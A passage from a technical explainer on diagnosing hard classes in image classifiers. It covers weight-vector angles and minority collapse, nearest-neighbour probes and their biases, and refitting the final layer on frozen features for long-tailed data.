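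To test the prediction, Fang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They kept three, five or seven of the ten classes at full size and reduced the number of images in the rest. The rare classes' weight vectors merged, and for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 this happened very close to the predicted imbalance ratio. Complete collapse requires extreme imbalance. With seven common classes, a ResNet-18 reached it on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 5,000, which leaves one image in each rare class. The vectors begin to crowd together at much lower ratios, and stronger weight decay lowers the ratio at which they collapse.

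In another experiment, they gave each rare class five or six images and each common class either the same number or a thousand times as many. The extra images of common classes lowered test accuracy on the rare ones, in some cases to below 10%, although the number of rare-class images stayed the same.

Liu and Liu saw no such harm in a similar experiment in 2021. They increased nine CIFAR-10 classes from 100 to 5,000 images each while holding the tenth at 100, and the tenth class's accuracy showed no clear decline. The two results are compatible because the ratio in their experiment never exceeded 50, and the only rare class's vector had no other rare vector to merge with.

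More recent evidence comes from outside image recognition. In *Toward Optimal Sampling Rate Selection and Unbiased Classification*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognize five activities of farm animals from wearable motion sensors. The weight vectors for walking, trotting and running were all less than 90 degrees apart, whereas five equally spaced vectors would be 104.5 degrees apart. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of minority collapse, but walking made up a fifth of the data, the same share it would have in a balanced dataset of five activities. The three gaits also resemble one another, which could have produced the same angles.

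Even on imbalanced data, wider angles do not always mean better accuracy. When Fang and colleagues repeated the rare images more often during training, the angles between the rare classes widened. On FashionMNIST, accuracy on the rare classes also rose, from 20.3% to 57.2% in one VGG network. But repeating the images a thousand times, the most they tried, never gave the best accuracy.

### The average angle on ImageNet

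If crowded weight vectors hurt rare classes, they might also explain hard classes on balanced data. In 2024, Cui and colleagues tested this with a measure called the class mean angle, or CMA, which is in fact an average of cosines:

CMA(i) = (1/C) × the sum over all classes j of cos(angle between w_i and w_j)

Here C is the number of classes, and the sum includes class i itself. A smaller value means a larger average angle. On ImageNet, most hard classes had smaller values than easy classes, so on average their weight vectors were further from the others. If crowding explained the failures, they would be closer.

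Cui and colleagues explained the wide angles as a side effect of poor features. They suggested that when two classes look alike, the loss pushes both their weight vectors and their features apart. If the features barely change, the classes end up with wide angles between their weight vectors and low accuracy. The researchers presented this as a hypothesis and used other tests to check it.

The average cosines differ very little between classes. For all 1,000 classes, the plotted values lie within about 0.005 of zero, which corresponds to angles between 89.7 and 90.3 degrees, a range of roughly 0.6 degrees. Training forces the averages into this narrow range, whichever classes look alike.

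#### Why training pushes the average towards zero

The argument that follows is an original derivation, though its first half rests on published results. By the training rule described earlier, an image with features h gives the weight vector of class c the gradient

(p_c − y_c) h

where p_c is the class's probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the values of y_c, so the gradients for all classes add up to zero. In the toy network with the desk photograph labelled "screen", the "screen", "monitor" and "ostrich" vectors move by 0.73, −0.72 and −0.01 times the features (all multiplied by the learning rate), and these movements cancel.

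A gradient step thus moves the weight vectors relative to one another but cannot change their sum,

S = w_1 + w_2 + … + w_C.

Weight decay does change S, because it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Nothing offsets this shrinkage, so S decays exponentially towards zero. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives this decay for any group of parameters where adding the same amount to each leaves the loss unchanged. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the linear layer before a softmax as an example.

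Cui and colleagues trained their ResNets for about 1.4 million steps, with a weight decay of 0.0001. By a rough calculation, this would shrink S to less than a thousandth of its initial length. They also used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next and would make S shrink much further.

Now suppose that all the weight vectors have the same length r, as they nearly do on ImageNet. Each cosine is then a dot product divided by r², and the average becomes

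CMA(i) = w_i · S / (C r²).

When S is zero, CMA is zero for every class, however close its nearest neighbour may be.

For example, suppose four vectors of length 1 lie in a plane. A and B point 10 degrees to either side of due east, and C and D point 10 degrees to either side of due west. A and B are 20 degrees apart, so a network would easily confuse them. A's cosines with all four vectors, including itself, are 1, 0.94, −1 and −0.94, which average zero. In a perfect frame of four vectors, every pair is 109.5 degrees apart and the average is also zero, so CMA does not distinguish the two arrangements.

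#### What the remaining differences may reflect

On ImageNet the norms are only nearly equal, so small differences in CMA survive. If the vector of class j is longer than average by a fraction ε_j (0.1 for 10%), and S is zero, then to a first approximation

CMA(i) ≈ −(1/C) × the sum over all classes j of ε_j × cos(angle between w_i and w_j).

A class therefore gets a slightly negative CMA if the classes around it have slightly longer weight vectors than average. Suppose a class has a cosine of 0.3 with each of 100 related classes, whose vectors are 10% longer than average, and the remaining classes contribute nothing. Its CMA is then about −0.003, well inside the range that Cui and colleagues plotted. They would interpret this value as a sign of unusually wide angles, even though the class has a hundred close neighbours.

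It is unknown whether such differences in length caused the pattern on ImageNet. Someone with the network's weights could find out by scaling all the vectors to the same length, subtracting their mean and checking whether hard classes still differ from easy ones in their angles to their most similar classes. Until then, the CMA result is weak evidence about where hard classes lie and almost no evidence about which pairs a network confuses.

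The exact cancellation also depends on the training method. It holds for ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, and for softened or blended labels that add up to 1. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which is common for vision transformers, rescale each weight's step based on that weight's own recent gradients, so the movements of the class vectors no longer cancel and S need not go to zero.

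In *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, Filus and Żarski (2025) trained six networks with Adam on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. In all six, the mean cosine over all pairs of weight vectors still ended up close to zero. However, a mean of zero over all pairs is a looser constraint than a sum of zero. With 100 classes, it allows an individual class a CMA of up to 0.1, so the measure may be slightly more informative in these networks.

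### Whether the loss drives look-alike classes apart

Cui and colleagues' explanation can be partly right even if CMA is a poor test of it. For each class, Filus and Żarski tracked the similarity between its weight vector and those of the most similar 5% of other classes. These similarities rose and then fell, peaking at around the 15th pass through the training images in convolutional networks and the 40th in vision transformers. Training thus seems to bring the weight vectors of related classes together at first and then move them somewhat apart, as the loss concentrates on the remaining confusions.

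But the weight vectors of related classes remain close together in trained networks. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) computed the cosines between all pairs of weight vectors in ten pretrained ImageNet classifiers, five vision transformers and five convolutional networks. They put the ten sets of values on a common scale and averaged them. The nearest neighbours of "hen" were other birds, those of "holster" were weapons, and those of "coral reef" were sea creatures. The individual networks produced similar groups.

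The example of normal curves on a line suggests why both tendencies occur. When two classes have equal spread σ and overlapping features, the loss is lowest when their weights differ by d/σ². With a spread of 1, the difference is 3 for means three units apart and 1 for means one unit apart. So the more two classes overlap, the closer their weight vectors should be, contrary to the proposed explanation. But if their training features do not overlap at all, the network can keep lowering the loss by moving the weight vectors further apart, until weight decay stops it. The push that Cui and colleagues described should therefore be strongest for classes that look alike but the network has learned to separate on its training images.

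### The nearest class and the most confused pairs

The angle from each class to its nearest neighbour is a better measure than the average angle, because a class's misclassified images usually go to a few other classes rather than equally to all 999. The two measures can differ greatly. In one network trained in the ordinary way, Zhu and colleagues found that the two closest weight vectors were 58.4 degrees apart, and their margin-based training widened this angle. In networks whose classes have similar norms, the average angle to all other classes would be about 90 degrees for both members of such a pair.

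In *Redesigning the classification layer by randomizing the class representation vectors*, Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2020) calculated the rank correlation, across all pairs of classes, between the cosine of the two weight vectors and the number of images of one class that the network mistook for the other. The correlation was 0.82 on STL-10, 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.61 on CIFAR-100 and 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The pairs with very similar vectors included "boy" and "girl", and "apple" and "orange".

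Filus and Żarski likewise found in 2025 that their six networks mostly confused classes with similar weight vectors, although this tendency weakened slightly towards the end of training. By then, many of the remaining mistakes involved unusual pictures, such as a dog hidden in a box, or doubtful labels.

Bersch and colleagues erased the main object from 1,137 ImageNet test pictures, filled in the background and had 35 networks classify the results. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the true one, roughly nine times the share expected by chance. Classes with neighbouring weight vectors thus tend to have similar settings as well as similar objects. A hard class may be close to another because, for example, both usually appear on a desk.

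None of this establishes that small angles cause errors. Two classes with similar pictures tend to have similar weight vectors and to be confused often, even if the classifier is as good as the features allow. Shalev and colleagues also replaced the learned vectors with fixed random ones, which removes the similarity. This changed average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by a point or less but raised it by 1.5 to 3.7 points on Tiny ImageNet, so learned angles may lower accuracy in some settings.

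Nobody appears to have published the nearest-class angle for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes alongside its accuracy. The 2020 correlations cover pairs of classes in small datasets, and the 58.4-degree angle is for one pair in one network. We therefore don't know whether hard ImageNet classes have closer neighbours than easy ones, but a pretrained network and a few lines of code would be enough to find out.

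#### Reading the angles

A small angle is not a fault in itself. If two weight vectors have the same length and the biases are equal, the boundary runs exactly midway between them, whether they are 20 or 90 degrees apart. What changes is how much the two logits can differ. For weight vectors of length r separated by an angle θ, the largest possible difference is

2 × r × ‖h‖ × sin(θ/2).

When the weight vectors of two classes have equal length and are 58.4 degrees apart, the distance between them is about 31% less than at a right angle. The smaller distance can lower the network's confidence when separating the two classes, and it makes a small difference in bias or norm shift the boundary further. With vectors of length 1, a bias difference of 0.5 moves the boundary by 0.35 units at 90 degrees, 0.51 at 58.4 degrees and 1.44 at 20 degrees.

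For each hard class, one can start with the three or four classes that receive most of its misclassified images in the confusion matrix, and note the angle between the weight vectors, the ratio of their norms and the difference in biases for each pair. Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, recommend measuring both the share of pairs with similar weights that the network confuses and the share of confusions that involve such pairs, because the two results mean different things. If the network confuses two classes with dissimilar weight vectors, the images are worth checking, since the confusion may come from a wrong label or from two objects in one picture.

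For each class i, the angle, norms and biases can then be combined into the distance from the class's mean features μ_i to its boundary with the rival class j.

distance = [(w_i − w_j) · μ_i + b_i − b_j] / ‖w_i − w_j‖

The means should come from images that the network did not train on, because features of training images cluster more tightly than features of new images. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation of the class's features in the same direction shows how much of the class is likely to fall on the wrong side. The results for the curves in the example on a line are as follows.

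| Features and boundary | Distance for A and B | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Means 3 apart, equal spread, boundary at 2.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 |
| Means 1 apart, equal spread, boundary at 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Means 3 apart, B twice as spread out, boundary at 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 0.75 |

Unequal distances suggest that the boundary is misplaced, while short distances on both sides suggest that the features overlap. Distances that differ only when measured in standard deviations suggest that the classes have unequal scatter.

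## Testing the features with nearest-neighbour classification

Inspecting the weights can show that a boundary is badly placed, but not how well the features would work without them. The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) probe tests this by replacing the linear classifier, including its weights and biases, with a vote among the k training images whose features are closest to those of the test image. If accuracy is still much lower on hard classes than on easy ones, the learned class weights cannot be the only cause of the gap.

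### From stored features to a vote

We first run each training image through the backbone, divide its feature vector by the vector's length, and store the result with the image's label. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, the stored vectors take about 10.5 GB at four bytes per number. We then compute and scale each test image's features in the same way. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so a test image's nearest neighbours are the k stored images whose vectors have the largest dot products with its own.

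In a plain vote, each neighbour counts once and the most common label wins. A weighted vote gives closer neighbours more influence. The version in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) gives each neighbour a weight of

exp(s / T)

where s is its cosine similarity to the test image and T is a constant called the temperature, set to 0.07. The two votes can disagree, as in this invented example with k = 5.

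| Neighbour's label | Cosine similarity | Plain vote | Weight (nearest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| screen | 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 |
| monitor | 0.80 | 1 | 0.24 |
| monitor | 0.79 | 1 | 0.21 |
| monitor | 0.78 | 1 | 0.18 |
| screen | 0.75 | 1 | 0.12 |

"Monitor" wins the plain vote by three to two, but "screen" wins the weighted one by 1.12 to 0.63. Both kinds of vote are in current use. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) uses a plain vote, and *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses a weighted one.

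The last step is to compute k-NN's per-class accuracy and the gap between easy and hard classes, as for the original network. As before, the easy and hard groups should come from one half of the test images and the accuracies from the other half. Otherwise k-NN will seem to narrow the gap just because it makes different mistakes from the original network.

### The result on ImageNet

In 2024, Cui and colleagues ran the probe on a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, using the training images as the stored examples, k = 20 and a plain majority vote. Accuracy was still extremely uneven across classes, which they took as confirmation that the features are the main problem.

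The k-NN results appear only in a plot, so we don't know how large the gap was or whether it was wider or narrower than the original 33.7 points. If it had fallen to 25 points, the plot would still have looked extreme, even though about a quarter of the original gap would have depended on the choice of classifier.

The test set is large enough that anyone repeating the experiment could detect much smaller changes in the gap, of a percentage point or two. Each third of the classes has about 16,650 test images. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 15% of them, or about 2,500, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √2,500 / 16,650, or 0.3 percentage points.

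### Choosing k, the distance and the layer

If k is very small, one odd or mislabelled neighbour can decide the vote, and if k is very large, the vote includes images that have little to do with the test image. Cui and colleagues took their k = 20 from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021). That paper introduced DINO, a method for training a backbone without labels, and found that 20 neighbours worked best in most runs. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested six image encoders on ImageNet with a plain vote and found the best k between 7 and 11. The most accurate encoder, SigLIP 2, reached 83.7% with one neighbour, 86.6% with nine, 86.3% with 21 and 85.4% with 51. On average, 20 is therefore a reasonable choice.

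Individual classes are more sensitive to k. When Volkov and colleagues chose the best k separately for each class, some classes gained up to 20 points, and average accuracy rose from 86.6% to 88.65%. Part of this gain is luck, because they chose k using the same 50 images per class that they scored. But k could also plausibly have a real effect. If a certain kind of screen appears in only six training images, it can supply at most six of 20 votes, however close those images are to the test image. The classes that gained most included fine-grained ones such as "Border collie" and ones that usually share the picture with other objects, such as "space bar". It is therefore safer to report the gap for several values of k than for one.

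The images used to choose a single k should be separate from those used for the final score. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) builds its store from 80% of the training images and checks its settings on the other 20%. *Masked Swingers* (2026) instead tunes k and the temperature on the images it scores. Doing this for every model keeps the comparison reasonably fair but makes all the accuracies slightly too high.

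The choice of distance can also change which neighbours are closest. Suppose a test image has the features (2, 1) and two stored images have (4, 2) and (2, 2). By straight-line distance, the second stored image is closer, at 1 unit against 2.24. By cosine similarity, the first is closer, because it points in the same direction as the test image. For vectors of length 1, the two measures always rank neighbours in the same order. *Masked Swingers* also rescales each feature to the same spread before normalising, which stops a few features with large values from dominating. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite images, compares raw and normalised distances on validation images and keeps whichever works better.

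To test the linear classifier, we must store the same vectors that it receives as input. In a ResNet, these come from the average-pooling step just before the final layer. A vision transformer has several candidates, such as a special summary vector or the average over all image patches, and choosing the wrong one means testing features that the classifier never used.

#### Signs of a bad setting

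Low k-NN accuracy does not prove that the features are bad, especially if a linear classifier does much better on the same features. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* reports that on the third convolutional layer of a network called Split-Brain, a linear classifier reached 35.4% on ImageNet but nearest neighbours reached only 8.9%. The layer contained useful information that distances did not reflect. A linear classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant features, whereas the distance includes every feature, and such layers can have more than 10,000 of them.

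A backbone that doesn't suit the images usually gives poor results for every k. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) classified 218 cuneiform signs using features learned from ImageNet, and accuracy was 6.1% to 8.4% for k from 1 to 20. Random guessing would give about 0.5%. Features learned from cuneiform roughly doubled the accuracy, to 13.7–17.0%, so changing the backbone helped much more than changing k.

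When the stored examples are imbalanced, poor features can produce a misleading pattern. In *Noisy Ostracods*, Hu, Hong and colleagues (2024) classified microscope pictures of ostracods (tiny crustaceans) by genus, using features from a network that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet pictures. k-NN accuracy rose from 13.8% with five neighbours to 30.5% with 11, then levelled off at 31.0%, just below the largest class's 31.4% share of the dataset. The features hardly separated the classes, so the vote went to the most common one. Hu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on the same dataset to about 96% accuracy, so the pictures contain enough information to tell the genera apart.

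A nearest-neighbour vote that always picks the class with the most stored images gets 100% accuracy on that class and 0% on all others. Judged by per-class accuracy alone, this could look like a difference in feature quality, when it mainly reflects the numbers of stored images. Counting how often each label wins reveals the problem. Storing the same number of images for every class prevents the bias caused by unequal numbers, although some classes may still win too often for other reasons.

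### When the training features have collapsed

A gap that remains under k-NN is good evidence that the linear classifier's weights are not the cause only if k-NN could have classified images differently from the linear classifier. It hardly can under neural collapse, where training has drawn all the features of a class together at its mean. The roughly 1,000 stored vectors for each ImageNet class are then all in one place, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any test image all belong to the class with the nearest mean, and k-NN becomes the nearest-class-mean rule.

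The trained classifier follows the same rule in that state, as Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. To see why, measure all vectors from the average of all features. The squared distance from an image's features h to the mean μ_c of class c is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 μ_c · h + ‖μ_c‖².

The first term is the same for every class. The last term is too, because collapsed class means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest dot product with h. The weight vectors are multiples of the means, so that class also has the highest logit.

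Suppose a network has collapsed the training features of two classes, placing all of A at 0 and all of B at 3, but the features of new images scatter with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 2 for B. The trained classifier, the nearest-class-mean rule and k-NN all put the boundary at 1.5, so all three get 93.3% of A and 77.3% of B right. The three results are not independent evidence of a 16-point gap, because they come from the same boundary. The gap would close if the boundary were at 1, a position that none of the three methods tests.

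Zhu and colleagues' measurements showed that ordinary ImageNet networks are only partly collapsed. Features within a class still vary, so k-NN can differ from the classifier, and Cui and colleagues' probe adds some information. The amount depends on the network, and one can estimate it by counting the test images to which all three methods give the same label. If they agree on 98% of the images, k-NN adds almost nothing. Even if they agree less often, the evidence is not fully independent, because training has pulled the features towards the weight vectors that the probe does not use.

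### The bias against scattered classes

The k-NN probe is also biased towards compact classes. If two classes have equally many stored images but one covers a larger region of feature space, its images are sparser. A test image from that class may then have more neighbours from the compact class than from its own.

With a single feature and an unlimited store, the effect is mild. The vote goes to the class with the higher density at the test image's position. For the earlier bell curves with unequal spreads, the densities are equal at about 1.42, which is also the boundary with the best average accuracy. This leaves a gap of nearly 14 points even without class weights, although moving the boundary to 1 would remove it. A linear classifier might therefore still be able to close a gap that remains under k-NN.

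The effect can become severe with more features. Suppose there are d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 for class A and 2 for class B, and the class means are still three units apart. The average squared distance between two images is the sum of their variances over all features, plus 9 if they belong to different classes. The average is therefore 2d for two images of A, 8d for two images of B and 5d + 9 for one of each.

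| Features (d) | Two images of A | Two images of B | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 59 |
| 100 | 200 | 800 | 509 |

With more than three features, an image of B is on average closer to the images of A than to those of its own class. With 100 features and 1,000 stored images per class, chance variation is too small to reverse this, so a vote among 20 neighbours would label nearly every image of B as A. The nearest-class-mean rule would still get 77.3% of B right, because its answer depends only on the direction between the two means. The vote's additional errors on B would therefore come from the probe.

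Scaling the features to length 1 does not remove the bias. Let a be the average cosine similarity between two images of A, b the same for B, and θ the angle between the class means. An image of B is on average more similar to the images of A than to those of B when

cos θ > √(b/a).

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, this happens whenever the means are less than 45 degrees apart.

Features in real networks are correlated, so 2,048 of them behave like a much smaller number of independent ones, and the bias should be weaker than in the table. Its size on ImageNet is unknown, but its direction is a concern for Cui and colleagues' result. They also found in 2024 that hard classes have more widely spread features, so the probe may make these classes look worse than the features alone would.

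Volkov and colleagues found a related effect in 2025 when they swapped ImageNet's training and test images, which left only 50 stored images per class. Accuracy fell for varied classes such as "wig" because too few stored images resembled any given picture. But a larger store can also lower accuracy for classes such as "bighorn sheep", which shares many pictures with "ram". The labels of the two are often wrong, so adding images makes a bighorn more likely to have a close neighbour with the wrong label.

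### Checks on the probe

The simplest check is to run the nearest-class-mean rule alongside k-NN on the same stored features. Kang and colleagues also tried this rule on long-tailed data in 2019. The rule uses one average per class, so the density of the stored images doesn't matter. If a hard class does much better with its mean than with k-NN, sparse neighbours are a likely reason. If it does much better with k-NN, that suggests the class has several separate clusters. The mean of a mixed class such as "tiger cat" may lie where there are few images of any of its animals.

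A store of images that the backbone did not train on avoids the collapse of the training features, but it will usually be small. Volkov and colleagues measured these accuracies with SigLIP 2 and nine neighbours for different numbers of stored images per class.

| Stored images per class | k-NN accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 77.5% |
| 50 | 80.9% |
| 100 | 82.6% |
| 250 | 84.2% |
| 500 | 85.4% |
| all (about 1,280) | 86.6% |

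Reducing the store to 50 images per class lowers accuracy by almost six points, even without any effect from collapse. A fair comparison needs two stores of the same size, one with 50 held-out images per class and the other with 50 training images per class. If the gap differs between the two, the difference is due to how the backbone treats images it has seen before. Someone training a new network can set aside the held-out images in advance. If the network is already trained, one can store half of the test images and score the other half.

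Another way to avoid collapse is to test features from earlier layers, which are usually less collapsed than those from the last layer. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) defines class means for each layer, so the nearest-class-mean rule can be applied at any depth. But earlier layers separate the classes less well. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), linear classifiers on 300 classes in a ResNet-152 reached their highest accuracy only at the end of the network. If a class is hard at every depth, the final layers did not create the problem, but a class that is hard only in an early layer may just need more processing.

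#### Backbones trained without labels

A self-supervised backbone learns from images without their labels, for example by giving similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Its training uses no class weights and cannot use labels to pull the features of each class towards their mean. If nearest-neighbour classification still does much worse on some classes than others, a classifier trained alongside the backbone cannot be the cause.

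*LocaLeJEPA* (2026) reports such differences for all of ImageNet. For every test image, the researchers found the 20 nearest training images and computed the share that belonged to the same class. With a small vision transformer trained by their method, the average share was 20% overall, 34% for the 16 fish classes and 12% for the 118 dog breeds. For individual classes, the average was 41% for "grey whale" and 8% for "alligator". A ResNet-50 variant trained by the same method had similar averages of 33% for fish and 12% for dogs.

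These shares are low partly because a class can win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other. Small vision transformers trained in this way reach about 50% k-NN accuracy, although on average only four of the 20 neighbours belong to the right class. The share is useful alongside accuracy because it can change even when the winning class doesn't. A class whose images are classified correctly with five of 20 votes is less secure than one whose images are classified correctly with 15.

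The low score for dogs does not necessarily mean that the backbone represents them badly. ImageNet divides dogs into 118 classes, so a spaniel's nearest neighbours can all be spaniels and still mostly have the wrong label. The comparison shows that scores can differ between classes even without learned class weights, but part of the difference comes from how finely the dataset divides its subjects. The comparison also used a different backbone from the one under investigation, whose features may fail for other reasons.

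### Comparing k-NN with a linear classifier, class by class

Backbones often rank the same by average accuracy whether they are tested with a linear classifier or k-NN. *Less Is More* found broad agreement between the two methods when comparing ways of selecting training images. The gap between the two scores varies, however. In the 2021 DINO experiments, a ResNet-50 scored 75.3% with a linear classifier and 67.5% with k-NN, while a small vision transformer scored 77.0% and 74.5%. The ResNet-50's 7.8-point drop could be spread evenly across classes or concentrated in the hard ones, and the averages cannot distinguish these cases.

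No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare k-NN with a trained linear classifier for each ImageNet class. The closest is Volkov and colleagues' comparison of k-NN with text prompts in SigLIP 2. This model can turn a phrase such as "a photo of a canoe" into a vector and compare it with an image's features. The text vector serves as the class's weight vector, so the prompts also form a linear classifier, with weights that come from language.

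For many classes, one method was 30 to 50 points more accurate than the other, and each method was better on some of these classes. These are the extremes among 1,000 classes, and the researchers had chosen the best k and the best prompt for each class on the test images, so luck may account for part of the difference. A misleading class name can also ruin a text vector, regardless of how good the image features are. Still, the result is a reason not to call a class's features bad just because one classifier fails on them.

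These differences are hard to exploit in practice. Using the test results to choose the better method for each class gave 91.8% accuracy. A practical rule, which uses the method whose answers for the predicted class were more often right on training images, reached 86.9%, compared with 86.55% for k-NN alone.

For a single class, the two classifiers are best compared image by image. Suppose that, of 50 test images, only k-NN is right on ten and only the linear classifier is right on four. K-NN is then 12 points more accurate, with a standard error of about √14 / 50, or 7.5 points, so the difference could easily be chance. If the counts are 16 and two instead, the advantage is 28 points and the standard error about 8.5. A class with such a clear advantage is a good candidate for refitting the linear classifier, because its features contain information that the current weights don't use.

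## Refitting the final layer on frozen features

The k-NN probe removes the learned weights but is itself biased against scattered classes. A more direct test is to freeze the backbone, compute each image's features, and fit new weights and biases for the linear classifier. If the new classifier does better on a class, the features already contained the necessary information, but the old classifier did not use it.

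This reasoning works in only one direction. If a refit narrows the accuracy gap by ten points, the old classifier was responsible for at least ten, because the best classifier on those features would do at least as well. If a refit changes nothing, another objective or more images might still have worked. Each refit therefore gives a lower bound on the classifier's share of the gap:

share ≥ (gap before − gap after) / gap before

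The bound means little without the average accuracy, because a classifier that guesses at random gets 0.1% of every ImageNet class right and so has no accuracy gap between classes. Neither the refit nor the choice of its settings can use the test images.

### Four refits for long-tailed data

In a 2019 paper on long-tailed data, Kang and colleagues trained a ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50, on ImageNet-LT for 90 epochs in the ordinary way. They then froze the backbone and compared four replacements for its classifier.

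The most obvious is to retrain. They discarded the old weights, started again from random ones and trained for ten passes with a different way of drawing images. If class j has n_j images, the probability of drawing an image from it is

n_j^q / (n_1^q + n_2^q + … + n_C^q).

Ordinary training uses q = 1, so a class with more images is sampled more often. Class-balanced sampling uses q = 0, which gives every class the same chance. On ImageNet-LT, each of the five images in the smallest class then appears 256 times as often as each of the 1,280 in the largest.

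A second method, τ-normalisation, needs no training. It divides each weight vector by a power of its own length,

new w_j = w_j / ‖w_j‖^τ,

and drops the biases, which had a negligible effect on the predictions. Setting τ to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 makes all the vectors equally long. In the earlier example where class A's vector was twice as long as B's, the boundary lay 63.4 degrees from A's vector. With τ = 0.7 the ratio of the lengths falls from 2 to 1.23, and the boundary moves to 50.9 degrees, close to the 45 degrees of equal lengths.

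Learned scaling also keeps the direction of each vector, but multiplies it by a number f_j that the researchers trained with class-balanced sampling. It adjusts only 1,000 numbers, whereas full retraining adjusts about two million. The fourth method, the nearest-class-mean rule, uses no learned weights.

| Classifier on the same features | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Average | Gap | Share removed |
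|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 | 58.2 | |
| Retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 | 34.5 | 41% |
| Learned scaling | 60.2 | 47.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 | 29.9 | 49% |
| τ-normalised (τ = 0.7) | 59.1 | 46.9 | 30.7 | 49.4 | 28.4 | 51% |
| Nearest class mean | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 28.5 | 51% |

(Accuracies in percent on a test set with equally many images per class. Frequent classes have more than 100 training images, medium ones 20 to 100 and rare ones fewer than 20. The last two columns are calculations from the published accuracies.)

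Retraining narrows the gap from 58.2 to 34.5 points, so the classifier was responsible for at least 41% of it. Rare classes gain 19.3 points, frequent ones lose 4.4, and average accuracy rises by 5.1. Every row gives a lower bound on the classifier's share of the gap, so the highest is the most informative. τ-normalisation, which divides each weight vector by a power of its length, raises that bound to 51% on this dataset with almost the same average accuracy.

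### How the share depends on the dataset and the objective

The same method removed more of the gap on two other long-tailed datasets in 2019. On iNaturalist 2018, which has photographs of 8,142 species, τ-normalisation reduced the gap from 14.0 points to 1.8 for a ResNet-50 trained for 200 passes, so the classifier accounted for at least 87% of the gap. Average accuracy rose from 65.8% to 69.3%. The nearest-class-mean rule made rare classes 2.3 points more accurate than frequent ones, but its average accuracy was only 63.1%, so the gap alone is not enough to judge a method.

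On Places-LT, a set of scenes in 365 categories, the estimate of the classifier's share of the gap can depend heavily on τ. The original gap was 37.5 points. It fell to 6.0 with τ = 0.8, the value Kang and colleagues chose on validation images, and to 19.9 when they let the network learn τ from the training images, which gave about 0.52. The classifier's share is at least 84% by the first result and at least 47% by the second, although average accuracy differs by only 1.1 points. The first bound is stronger, but anyone who had tried only the second setting would have blamed the features for about half of the gap.

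Further experiments from 2019 suggest that the features did not need rebalancing. When Kang and colleagues trained the whole ResNeXt-50 with class-balanced sampling from the start, its accuracy on frequent classes was 61.8%, about the same as with the retrained classifier, but its accuracy on rare classes was only 15.5%, compared with 27.0% for the retrained classifier. Retraining the whole ordinary network with balanced sampling gave an average of 46.3%, compared with 49.5% for retraining the classifier alone. Balanced sampling helped to place the boundaries between classes but produced worse features, probably because it repeated the few rare images so often.

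The remaining 28 points on ImageNet-LT are harder to attribute. They may come from features that the network learned mostly from frequent classes. Gaba (2025), in *Improving Long-Tailed Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax and Metric Learning*, points out that repairing only the classifier assumes that rare classes look like frequent ones, which need not be true. But they may also come from the refit itself, because a class with five training images provides very little data for setting 2,048 weights.

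In the 2019 experiments, making the classifier more flexible by adding one hidden layer lowered average accuracy from 49.4% to 48.0%, and adding two lowered it to 47.7%. Kang and colleagues suggested that the backbone already separates the classes well enough for a linear classifier. But a shortage of images would produce the same result, because a more flexible classifier overfits when it has few examples. ImageNet-LT could help separate these explanations, because the images removed to create it still exist. One could train the backbone on the reduced dataset, freeze it, and refit the classifier on all 1.28 million images. Any gap that remained would be much stronger evidence that the features are at fault.

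### Why these repairs have nothing to correct on balanced data

These refits all undo an advantage that comes from class size. *Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem* (Hasegawa and Sato, 2023) analyses a form of retraining that weights the loss so that every class counts equally and applies weight decay. If the features are centred on zero and there are many classes, each new weight vector is close to a fixed multiple of its class's mean features. In their networks, the mean training features of frequent classes were between a fifth and a half as long as those of rare classes, so retraining implicitly gave rare classes longer weight vectors.

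One can make the same correction directly from the class frequencies, a method called logit adjustment. If P_k is the fraction of training images in class k, the additive version changes the logits and the multiplicative version changes the weights:

new logit of k = logit of k − τ ln P_k

new w_k = (w_k / ‖w_k‖) × 1 / P_k^γ

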